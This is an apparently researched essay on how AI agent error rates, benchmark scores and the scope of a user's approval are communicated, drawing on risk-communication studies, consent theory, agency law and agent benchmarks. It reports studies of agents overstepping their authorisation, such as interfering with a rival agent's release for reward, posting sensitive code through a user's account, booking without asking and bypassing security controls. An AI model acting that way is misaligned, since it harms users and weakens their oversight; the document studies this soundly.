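Many people struggle with basic questions about probability. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues (1997) asked American women, nearly all of whom had finished high school, three such questions, including how many heads to expect in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and how to write a 1 in 1,000 chance as a percentage. Only 16% answered all three correctly, so a company that publishes a failure rate of "0.1%" can't assume its customers will know what that means.

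### Formats that help

Natural frequencies give a risk as a number of cases out of a whole group. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students problems such as working out what a positive medical test means. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled 35 studies and found correct-answer rates of 4% and 24%. The format helps a lot, but most people still get these problems wrong.

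Users can also misread error rates when an automated review stops an agent's actions. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous, and the reviewing model stops 90% of the dangerous actions and 9% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it stops nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 89 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about one stop in eleven is justified, which a user would be unlikely to guess from the 90% figure.

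Stating absolute risks also keeps people from mistaking a large relative change for a large absolute one. In 1995 British authorities warned that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill, and Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions the following year. Similarly, a company could advertise that its new agent "halves lost files" when the rate has fallen from 2 in 10,000 tasks to 1. A review by Akl and colleagues (2011) found no clear difference in how well people understood absolute and relative risk reductions, but people perceived relative reductions as larger and found them more persuasive.

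Icon arrays show a risk as a grid of symbols, with the affected cases in another colour. Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009) found that icon arrays helped people judge how much a treatment reduced a risk, including people who were poor with numbers. In an experiment by Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), adding an icon array to the success rates of heart treatments made other patients' accounts less influential in the choice between them. An icon array might likewise help a user who has just read about Summer Yue's inbox. However, a grid of 100 symbols cannot show a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a grid of 10,000 would be hard to read on a phone.

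### From one step to a year of use

A drug's leaflet can give the risk of a whole course of treatment, but an agent's task may take hundreds of steps. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps of a task go right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To get through 100 steps without error 99% of the time, the agent would need to be 99.99% reliable at each one.

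Rare failures also add up over many tasks. If an agent fails at 2% of tasks, a user who gives it one task a week has a good chance of seeing a failure within a year:

1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 65%

People rarely work out unprompted how a small risk adds up over repeated use. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told two groups of students about the same risk of a serious car accident, giving one group the chance per trip and the other the chance over a lifetime of driving. Fewer than 10% of the per-trip group said the information would make them wear a seat belt more often, compared with 39% of the lifetime group.

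Both calculations assume that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Agents often break this assumption in the user's favour by noticing and correcting their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes much of the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. If the agent in the example caught nine errors in ten, its chance of finishing 100 steps without an uncorrected error would rise from 37% to about 90%.

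Errors can also cluster. An agent that misreads a request at the start may get every later step wrong. In an extreme case, an average error rate of 1% per step could mean that 99 runs in 100 are flawless and the other is wrong at every step.

Failures can also cluster among users, because some people's tasks are harder than others'. The table below shows what could happen to 1,000 people who each run a task weekly for a year, if an average of 2% of tasks fail.

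| How failures are spread | People with at least one failure | Average failures per affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Every run has a 2% chance of failing | About 650 | 1.6 |
| Runs have a 4% chance of failing for half the people and never fail for the rest | About 440 | 2.4 |
| Every run fails for 20 people and never for the rest | 20 | 52 |

The expected total is 1,040 failures in every row because it is the same whether or not failures are independent. A company that knows only the average can therefore predict how many failures there will be, but not how many people will have one.

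### What an average hides

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate reliability from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes. They borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or how well it copes with changes such as a reworded request or a tool that fails
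- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does

One measure of consistency averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. Of two agents that are both 50% accurate, one that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the others scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0. If conditions stay the same, a user can learn from one trial whether the consistent agent can do a job, but a successful trial of the inconsistent agent gives little reassurance that it will succeed again.

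Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the chance that it breaks a rule by the average severity of the result, then subtracting the product from 1. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25 and the worst have a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits the worst kind in 1%. Most people would prefer the agent with the minor violations. Rabanser and colleagues also measure frequency and severity separately, and leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which most of an agent's failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole run, not just the final result.

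Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Much more capable models have come out since, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed. The study's measure of predictability suggests that accurate confidence reports could help users more than a better average. An agent that succeeded at about 60% of the tasks for which it reported 60% confidence could warn its user about the particular task she had just assigned.

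### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks at which the model would succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

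Hours and minutes are easy to misread, even though they sound easier to understand than a benchmark score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended. A 50% horizon also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty does not rise steadily with length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

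Someone giving an agent control of their mailbox would probably want it to be more than 80% reliable. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Better models have also made horizon estimates less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The horizons also depend on uncertain measurements of how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026)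 reports that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the estimated rate of progress.

The type of task matters even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's kind of task. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when he compares the same models. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. Still, a user who relied on the longer figure could badly overestimate what an agent would do with her untidy files.

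### What 41.3% means for one task

Anthropic released its most capable public model on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real paid freelance projects. The score is the share of projects in which judges considered the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's.

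A percentage like this confuses people who do not know what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of days with such conditions. New York was the only city where most people chose this meaning, while many in the European cities thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. A reader could similarly take 41.3% to mean that the agent finishes 41.3% of each project, or that it has a 41.3% chance of succeeding at whatever she assigns.

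Someone about to delegate a similar freelance project can learn from the score that the result will more likely than not fall short of a professional's, so she should leave time to check or redo it. She can also see that Fable 5.2 scored far higher than Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

An ordinary user cannot tell whether her project resembles the easy or the hard ones, or whether a second attempt would help. The same model scored 51.4% on a test of business workflows and 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, and she may not know which test is closest to her task. Anthropic also obtained the 41.3% figure at high effort, a setting that lets the model do more work on a problem, and her setting may be lower. If she asks about biology or cybersecurity, safeguards may pass her question to a less capable model.

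A user's own standards may also differ from the judges'. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Above all, the score measures the quality of finished work, not the damage an agent may do along the way. The other 58.7% of projects could include work that fell just short and that a client could easily correct. The score also doesn't show how often an agent with access to a client's accounts would delete something. A user could reasonably prefer an agent that scored 30% but never changed or deleted the wrong file.

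### A risk statement for one task

A more useful statement would describe one task under known conditions. The example below uses invented figures and omits the other risks that a full disclosure would cover.

An error-rate notice for an agent that archives newsletters could read: "In November 2026 we tested this version of the agent once on each of 10,000 mailboxes of up to 20,000 messages. In 9,600, it did what the user wanted. In 300, it left some newsletters in the inbox, and in 90, it archived other mail, which you can move back. In the remaining 10, it permanently deleted mail the user wanted to keep. The true rate of such deletions is probably between 5 and 18 in 10,000. If 10,000 people ran this task every week for a year, we would expect about 520 permanent losses, but we do not know whether these would affect many people once or a few people repeatedly. You can prevent permanent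 losses by blocking deletion in your settings. We have not tested larger mailboxes. We will send you new figures when we change the model."

The statement uses the same denominator throughout because people often pay more attention to the number of victims than to the size of the group. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), people rated a disease that killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second was almost twice as deadly.

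Van der Bles, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and less than vague wording about uncertainty did. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. A company that admits to a range of 5 to 18 may therefore lose little trust, even if it worries about looking incompetent.

To fill in such a statement, a company would need the following data.

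| Data | What the company could learn |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs on many varied mailboxes | Whether failures recur in the same mailboxes |
| Records of whole runs, checked against what each user wanted | Whether the agent did damage that its final report left out |
| The cost of each failure and whether the user could undo it | How many failures were serious |
| Separate results for each setting and any substitute model | Which figures apply to a particular user |
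| Numbers of tasks and failures in ordinary use | Whether the test mailboxes resembled real ones |
| The version tested and the date | When the figures need replacing |

The rarest failures take the most tests to measure. If a company ran 10,000 tests without permanently losing any mail, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of loss was below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, up to 15,000 of a million weekly users could still lose mail within a year, assuming independent runs. The company would also need to test its statement of the error rate on ordinary users, as Knapp, Raynor and colleagues did with their rewritten information sheet, because a format that works for medical risks may not work for agent errors.

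Even a well-tested statement covers only the failures that testers thought to look for.

### When the model changes

A company may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same after its trial. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Fable 5.1 later scored 17.9%, and its successor more than doubled that score. A user who knew only the 2.5% figure would now greatly underestimate what agents can do.

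An agent's average failure rate can fall while some tasks become riskier. Suppose an update reduces failures from 400 to 200 in 10,000 runs but increases permanent deletions from 10 to 20. The company could truthfully announce that the agent fails half as often, but the risk of permanent deletion, which matters most to someone with an irreplaceable mailbox, would have doubled.

Model updates also make yearly risk figures less reliable, because those figures assume the current version stays in use all year. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so someone who uses an agent weekly might complete about ten tasks before the model changes.

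A company can test software more quickly and safely than a drug, because it can run thousands of tests at once on copies of a mailbox without endangering anyone. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model over about 1,000 runs, partly because people have to review suspicious results. That is slower than releasing an update but much faster than a drug trial. A company could repeat its tests before switching users to a new model, or let them keep the old one until it had the results. If it did neither, it should at least mark the old error rates as out of date.

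## How far approval at the start of a task reaches

A user who knows exactly how often an agent fails can still be surprised by what it does when it succeeds. Suppose she tells it, "Book me a flight to Lisbon under 300 euros." It finds a refundable ticket for €320 and a non-refundable one for €280. It could then take any of these steps without asking her:

1. choose a free seat by the window
2. give the airline her passport number
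3. buy the non-refundable ticket
4. join the airline's discount club, which cuts the refundable fare to €295 and is free for a month, then costs €60 a year
5. open a credit account in her name, which takes €50 off the refundable fare

Her request doesn't mention or rule out any of these steps. She would probably be annoyed if the agent asked about the seat, but alarmed if it didn't ask about the credit account. Philosophers and courts have worked out several ways to tell which steps a person's approval covers.

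### What her request supports

Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* defines the scope of a person's consent as the range of actions they permit by giving it. One theory limits this range to what the person intends to allow. Another adds that they must communicate that intention to the other party. Dougherty rejects both because people can permit things they did not intend to. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a homeowner who invites a friend to bring his dog, which she believes is a golden retriever but is actually a Labrador. The friend may still bring the dog, even if she privately wanted no Labradors, because her words plainly covered it.

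Under Dougherty's own "Due Diligence Principle", consent covers an action if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person giving consent meant it to. This includes evidence that the other party already has and evidence they have a duty to gather, perhaps by asking. Conventions, context and past dealings can all be relevant. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

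The user's request clearly covers choosing a seat and giving the airline her passport number, because travellers know that airlines assign seats and often require passport details. It may or may not cover buying a non-refundable ticket. Cheap fares are often non-refundable, but a calendar entry reading "Lisbon, to be confirmed" would count against buying one, and an agent with access to her calendar should check it. Nothing in her request suggests that she wants to join a club or borrow money. The agent would also need stronger evidence of her approval to open the credit account than to choose the seat, because a mistake could affect her credit record.

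Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty confuses acting without consent with failing to check for consent. In Ichikawa's example, a patient agrees to a biopsy, but in such faltering English that the doctor cannot be sure the patient has understood. A doctor who goes ahead without checking is careless, but has not assaulted the patient. Similarly, the user may have meant her request to include non-refundable tickets, although the agent had no good evidence of this and did not ask. If she did, Dougherty's view implies that she did not consent to the purchase, while Ichikawa's implies that she consented and the agent was careless. Ichikawa's description seems more natural, but a company should fix the agent either way, because its next guess may be wrong.

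Woodard worries, more practically, that Dougherty's principle requires so much evidence and moral reasoning that people would struggle to settle a dispute with it. An agent with access to years of a user's email can gather evidence quickly, but the evidence does not settle what counts as a reasonable interpretation. Dougherty also thinks consent matters because one person can cite it to justify his behaviour to another. With an AI agent, the company that designed it would have to provide the justification.

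### What a human agent could do

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as brokers and business managers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. These rules apply when two persons have agreed to the relationship, so they do not treat software as a legal agent, but they address the same problem of incomplete instructions.

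The person who gives the instructions is called the principal. An agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do it. His authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to her objectives, as he reasonably understands them. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on his principal's behalf, but not a gaming system.

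The seat and the passport number are like the petrol. The discount club is harder to justify, because the user did not ask for a refundable ticket. A company might argue that joining was necessary to buy one for under €300 without opening a credit account, but even a useful step has to fit a reasonable understanding of the user's wishes.

In a similar illustration from the Restatement, a photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands that this does not include making other agreements. A magazine's cheque has a term on the back that anyone who endorses it releases all claims against the magazine. The manager's authority to deposit the cheque does not extend to giving up the photographer's claims. Likewise, permission to buy a ticket does not include accepting every other contract that an airline attaches to the sale.

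An agent's authority can also end during a task, when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If an agent is comparing fares to Lisbon and an email arrives cancelling the user's meeting there, the agent should stop and check with her, even though she has not withdrawn her request. An agent that can read more of a user's correspondence will more often have reason to doubt an earlier instruction.

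The rules are stricter when an agent has something to gain. A human agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business unless she consents. He must first tell her the material facts, and her consent must concern a specific act or a specified type of act that she could reasonably expect. If the company behind the booking agent earned a commission on each new credit account, a line in its terms saying that users accept whatever the agent does would not meet this standard.

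Agency law mostly provides remedies after an agent has overstepped. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that modern software engineering, particularly designs in which one program must request services from another, addresses several concerns about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. For example, a payment service could refuse any charge above €300. That limit would stop the agent from buying the €320 ticket, but not from opening a credit account, which costs nothing at first.

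### Operating on the other ear

Courts have had to decide how far a patient's consent extends when a surgeon finds something unexpected. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was in a worse state and operated on that one instead. Her family doctor was in the room and did not object. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the operation was a battery unless she had consented to it, expressly or by implication. It treated the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith as relevant only to how much he should pay her.

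The court allowed an exception for a surgeon who discovers an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health if left alone. In *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956), the North Carolina Supreme Court went further. A surgeon removing a woman's appendix found enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them. She later developed a painful inflammation of a vein in her leg, and sued. The court ruled for the surgeon. It reasoned that doctors often cannot complete a diagnosis until they open the patient up, so courts should read consent to an internal operation as general unless evidence shows otherwise. The surgeon may then treat a diseased condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgement requires it.

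The two cases differ partly in how closely the extra treatment was connected with the agreed operation. The non-refundable ticket resembles the cysts, since the agent comes across it while doing what the user asked. Opening the credit account is more like operating on the other ear. An agent that did so to save her €50 might have served her interests well, but under *Mohr* that would bear on compensation, not on whether she had consented.

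*Kennedy* also depends on the patient being unconscious, with nobody available to consent for her. An agent can usually message its user. Even if the user is on a plane and cannot answer, she will probably lose no more than a cheap fare if the agent waits, whereas the woman in *Kennedy* might have needed a second operation. Agents therefore have less room to improvise under the surgical cases than surgeons do.

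### Able to act, but not asked to

Each of the five steps is technically possible if the browser holds the user's passport details and payment card. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, distinguishes technical permission, where the system will not stop an action, from delegation, where someone has assigned it. Overreach is taking an action that is permitted but not delegated. For instance, an engineer may have the password to another team's server, but restarting it would be overreach if nobody had assigned that task.

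Companies could narrow this gap by giving an agent only the access each task requires. Kanchi argues that organisations cannot realistically do so for every task, because assignments may change hourly while access rules change slowly. A single user has fewer tasks to manage but no IT department. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, still wants companies to limit personal assistants' access in this way.

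Kanchi tested what makes agents go beyond their assigned task. In one experiment, two agents each prepared a software release on a shared system. Each could cancel the other's work but was assigned only its own release. No agent interfered with the other's work when its list of options left out that action, even though it had the tool to do so. When the list included the action and stated its payoff, and the agents were competing for a reward, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 trials, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer Claude models refused in all 100 trials of a comparable test.

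This experiment studied competing agents, not shopping, but it suggests that how a system presents an unauthorised action can matter as much as whether the agent can take it. Airlines already display offers such as "Join now and save €25" beside the fare, which may make an agent more likely to join the club even if no one has attacked it.

### What AuthorizationBench measures

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured overreach directly. Each task in their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has a contract that specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and one or more actions that the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completed the task by reporting the correct fix, but it also posted sensitive code on the forum through the user's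 account without authorisation.

The researchers collected 44 real cases of overreach from sources such as news reports, online forums and legal documents, and turned each into a task. They then changed the setting, the possible harm or the pressure on the agent to create 242 more. The agents worked in simulated accounts, where nothing blocked the unauthorised actions but they could always finish without them. Another model played the user, answering when an agent contacted it but never volunteering a warning. The researchers ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools:

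286 tasks × 4 models × 2 levels × 3 harnesses = 6,864 runs

The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate varied from 10.5% for one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Configurations that completed more tasks did not overstep less, and extra reasoning barely changed the overall rate. More than a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so a test for such harm alone would have missed those cases.

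In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often when they faced an ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when they met a malicious instruction (17.6%). Ordinary pressures included vague requests, urgent items next to the ones the user had asked about and, much as in Summer Yue's inbox, so much material that an early limit faded from the agent's context. A warning about prompt injection would not prepare a user for any of these.

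Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between models, harnesses, reasoning levels and domains, but it does not show that asking prevents overreach. Agents asked at least one question in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these (68.4%) they asked only after first overstepping. In the other 99, they asked beforehand and overstepped anyway, perhaps because they had asked about something else. A real user might be slower to answer than the simulated one, or tire of the questions.

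The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations. In 24.3% of these 720 combinations, the agent overstepped at least once. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, the figure would be about 47%. Agents therefore tend to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks, so users can infer little about how an agent will handle an inbox from its good behaviour when booking flights.

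### Why one in five is not an everyday rate

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of tasks. The researchers write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect this to happen in one of them, but their results do not support that for everyday use. They started from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and built a pressure to overstep into every task. Nobody knows how often such pressures arise in everyday use. If they arose in one task in 50, and agents never overstepped without them, the rate would be 19.2% divided by 50, or about 1 in 260.

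The benchmark can also miss overreach because it counts only the actions listed in the contract. If the contract for the Lisbon flight listed the credit account but not the discount club, an agent that joined the club would appear to have stayed within its limits. The tasks were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they could not show whether agents gradually exceed their instructions over days. AuthorizationBench is better suited to comparing models under the same pressures than to predicting how often a user's own agent will overstep.

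The list also requires somebody to decide where the limit lies, which is not always obvious. A person who checked 100 runs disagreed with the automated judge about three. In one, the user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent some performance dates, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person, unlike the judge, considered this overreach.

Reports from users cover a wider range of failures, but they are no better as a measure of frequency. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Laban and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities interested in AI, several of them devoted to coding. They found 6,623 reports of failures and sorted them into 23 categories. Of these reports, 7.5% were about agents working outside the task, 4.2% were about agents taking consequential actions without asking, and only 1.2% were about agents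 asking unnecessarily.

People may be more likely to post about a deleted file than a needless question. When the researchers described failures to 73 experienced users, the share who had encountered each kind was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. But the severity ratings these users gave were consistent with the posts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users rated needless questions about 1.9 on average, and agents that bypassed security controls about 4.2.

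Users expected the failures they considered most serious, including consequential actions taken without asking, to be the hardest to notice. This is a problem for the suggestion that agents should act first and let users object later. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving agents, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light, long enough for a free month in a discount club to become a paid membership.

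### The assistant who improvises

A good human assistant booking a flight does not call her employer about every seat. Riedl and Desai note in *AI Agents and the Law* that instructions are expected to leave gaps in both computer science and law. If approval covered only the steps a user had foreseen, she would gain little by delegating the task. Defenders of more independent agents can also argue that users delegate partly because they don't know the best way to do something, and that an agent may find a saving they would not have thought of.

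This convincingly answers anyone who wants consent to every step, but neither Dougherty nor agency law requires that. Both let an agent choose the means to an end its user has set. They disagree with the defenders of improvisation about steps that commit the user to something else. A good assistant also knows when to call and ask. Vogel recounts that the investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee. It could have improvised by trying more restaurants, then let him decide whether to book.

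An agent can decide when to ask by weighing the expected loss from acting against the expected loss from deferring to the user. Pochampally and colleagues, who studied students' regret about delegating to agents, trace this idea to Horvitz, who argued that automated systems should work this way. If the agent estimates a 10% chance that the user will have to cancel her trip, the non-refundable ticket carries an expected loss of €28, which justifies a short question. A wrong guess about the seat matters so little that asking is not worthwhile.

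But this calculation cannot determine what the user has authorised. The agent could be right that the average customer gains from opening the credit account and still have borrowed in the user's name without permission. Expected costs are useful for deciding whether to check a doubtful step, but a step clearly outside the request needs new consent even if it seems beneficial.

### When the agent should ask again

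The agent should ask for consent again when a step creates an obligation that the task did not call for, when events have undermined the reason for the original request, or when it cannot undo a step and has real doubt about whether the user wants it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that users care more about whether a step is irreversible and visible to other people than about high stakes alone, although only one of their five tasks had the agent contact anyone.

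| Step | Should the agent ask first? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a free seat | No | She has said she needs an aisle seat, and none is left |
| Give the airline her passport number | No, if the booking requires it | An unfamiliar website wants it before showing any prices |
| Buy the non-refundable ticket | Yes, if her plans look uncertain | Her dates are firm and she regularly buys such tickets |
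| Join the discount club | Yes | She has told it to use free trials and cancel them in time |
| Open a credit account | Yes | Only a separate instruction to apply for credit |

The agent should ask before it completes the booking, and tell the user what she would be agreeing to. If it asks only "Shall I complete the booking?", she won't know that completing it involves a credit application. If it says "The refundable ticket is €320. I can get it for €270 if you open a credit account, or buy a non-refundable one for €280", she can choose between the options. She can also raise her limit by €20, which the agent had no authority to do for her.

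If she doesn't answer, the agent should not treat her silence as approval. It could hold the fare if the airline allows this, or let it go and report what it found. She will sometimes miss a cheap ticket as a result. A user who would rather risk her money than her time can say so in advance, for instance by allowing non-refundable tickets up to €300, and the agent then doesn't need to ask.

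## Whether plan previews, prompts and standing rules inform users

The traveller bound for Lisbon could set a standing rule on whether the agent may buy non-refundable tickets, or wait for a permission prompt when it finds one. Some agents also offer a dry run or a plan preview, which lists the intended steps for the user to approve before the agent starts. Unlike terms of service, all of these concern the task she has just set, so they could in principle give her the understanding that terms do not.

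| Device | What she could learn | What she may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | The agent will compare fares, then buy the cheapest | Which ticket that will turn out to be, and whether the agent will follow the plan |
| Permission prompt | It is about to buy a €280 ticket with no refund | What it has already done, and what the purchase will lead to |
| Standing rule | Which kinds of purchase it will make without asking | Which actual purchases the rule will cover |
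| Dry run | How the finished booking and calendar entry would look | Whatever the trial cannot reproduce |

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* argues that a person overseeing an agent needs access to the relevant facts as well as the power and authority to intervene. Plan previews, prompts and standing rules give the user a chance to say no, but it is less clear whether they give her enough facts to know when she should.

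### What a dry run can show

A prompt often shows the user a command whose wording may not reveal its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run a routine command for building a program. If the project contains a malicious component, the same command can also read the user's login key for other computers and change her settings, and she could not learn this from reading the prompt.

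Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of them, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context when the software compressed a long session. Summer Yue suspected that this had happened to her agent. The researchers then built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area so the user can review them before making them permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes, though the test does not show that a user would have spotted them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

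Undoing a file change works because a computer can keep a private copy of its own files. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an action can be exactly reversed only if three conditions hold: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person undoing the action can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A change to a file on the user's own disk can meet all three. Even then, restoring an old copy may erase what a colleague has added since.

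An agent booking a flight on a live website cannot make a private copy of the airline's booking system. It can fill in the form and stop before the final button to show the user the price and conditions. But by then it may have sent the airline her passport number, and the only way to find out whether the payment will succeed is to pay. *Speculative Actions* (2025) proposes speeding up agents by letting them try likely next steps early, but only steps that can be reversed or repaired, and it warns against trying this carelessly with orders. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, notes that undoing an agent's work cannot retract what outside parties have already seen. A full dry run would require the airline to accept test bookings.

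YoloFS has a similar limit, since holding back changes cannot retrieve a password that an agent has already sent to someone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that products tell users when an action cannot be undone and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up to an email sent by mistake. Deciding which actions need that warning is hard. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents use, and put 115 of them in the least reversible of five classes. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, the reviewed rating matched the draft for only 75. Some of the disagreement was over whether to count the chance that someone else would see a change.

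### Faulty plans that look fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people could judge a plan before an agent carried it out. The analysis covers 248 people recruited online who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as it came, some could do both and the rest could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was perfect.

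In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to exchange 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left one out. Although a tutorial had explained this rule to participants, 80–89% of those who could not edit the plan said they trusted it to produce the right result, and it never did. Letting people edit the plan raised the success rate to only 10–13%.

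Across all six tasks, participants who saw the original plans trusted the flawed ones (79–97%) about as often as the perfect ones (81–97%). These figures slightly understate how well people judged the plans, because one flawed plan, for paying off a credit card, still produced the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. People who edited plans also made some good ones worse, lowering the average quality of the three perfect plans to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

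The agent also got the task wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a perfect plan. For example, it planned a trip to Japan correctly but then usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who could correct each action got this task right 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for the others. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so these failure rates are out of date. But users may still struggle to spot a flaw in a tidy, plausible plan, and flaws could become harder to notice as they become rarer.

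According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of permission prompts. People evidently read plans and have opinions about them, but they may reject one without considering what could go wrong. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and the user knows best whether she wants that. She may reject it because it solves the wrong problem or because reading it gave her a better idea. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since the agent has not yet done the work.

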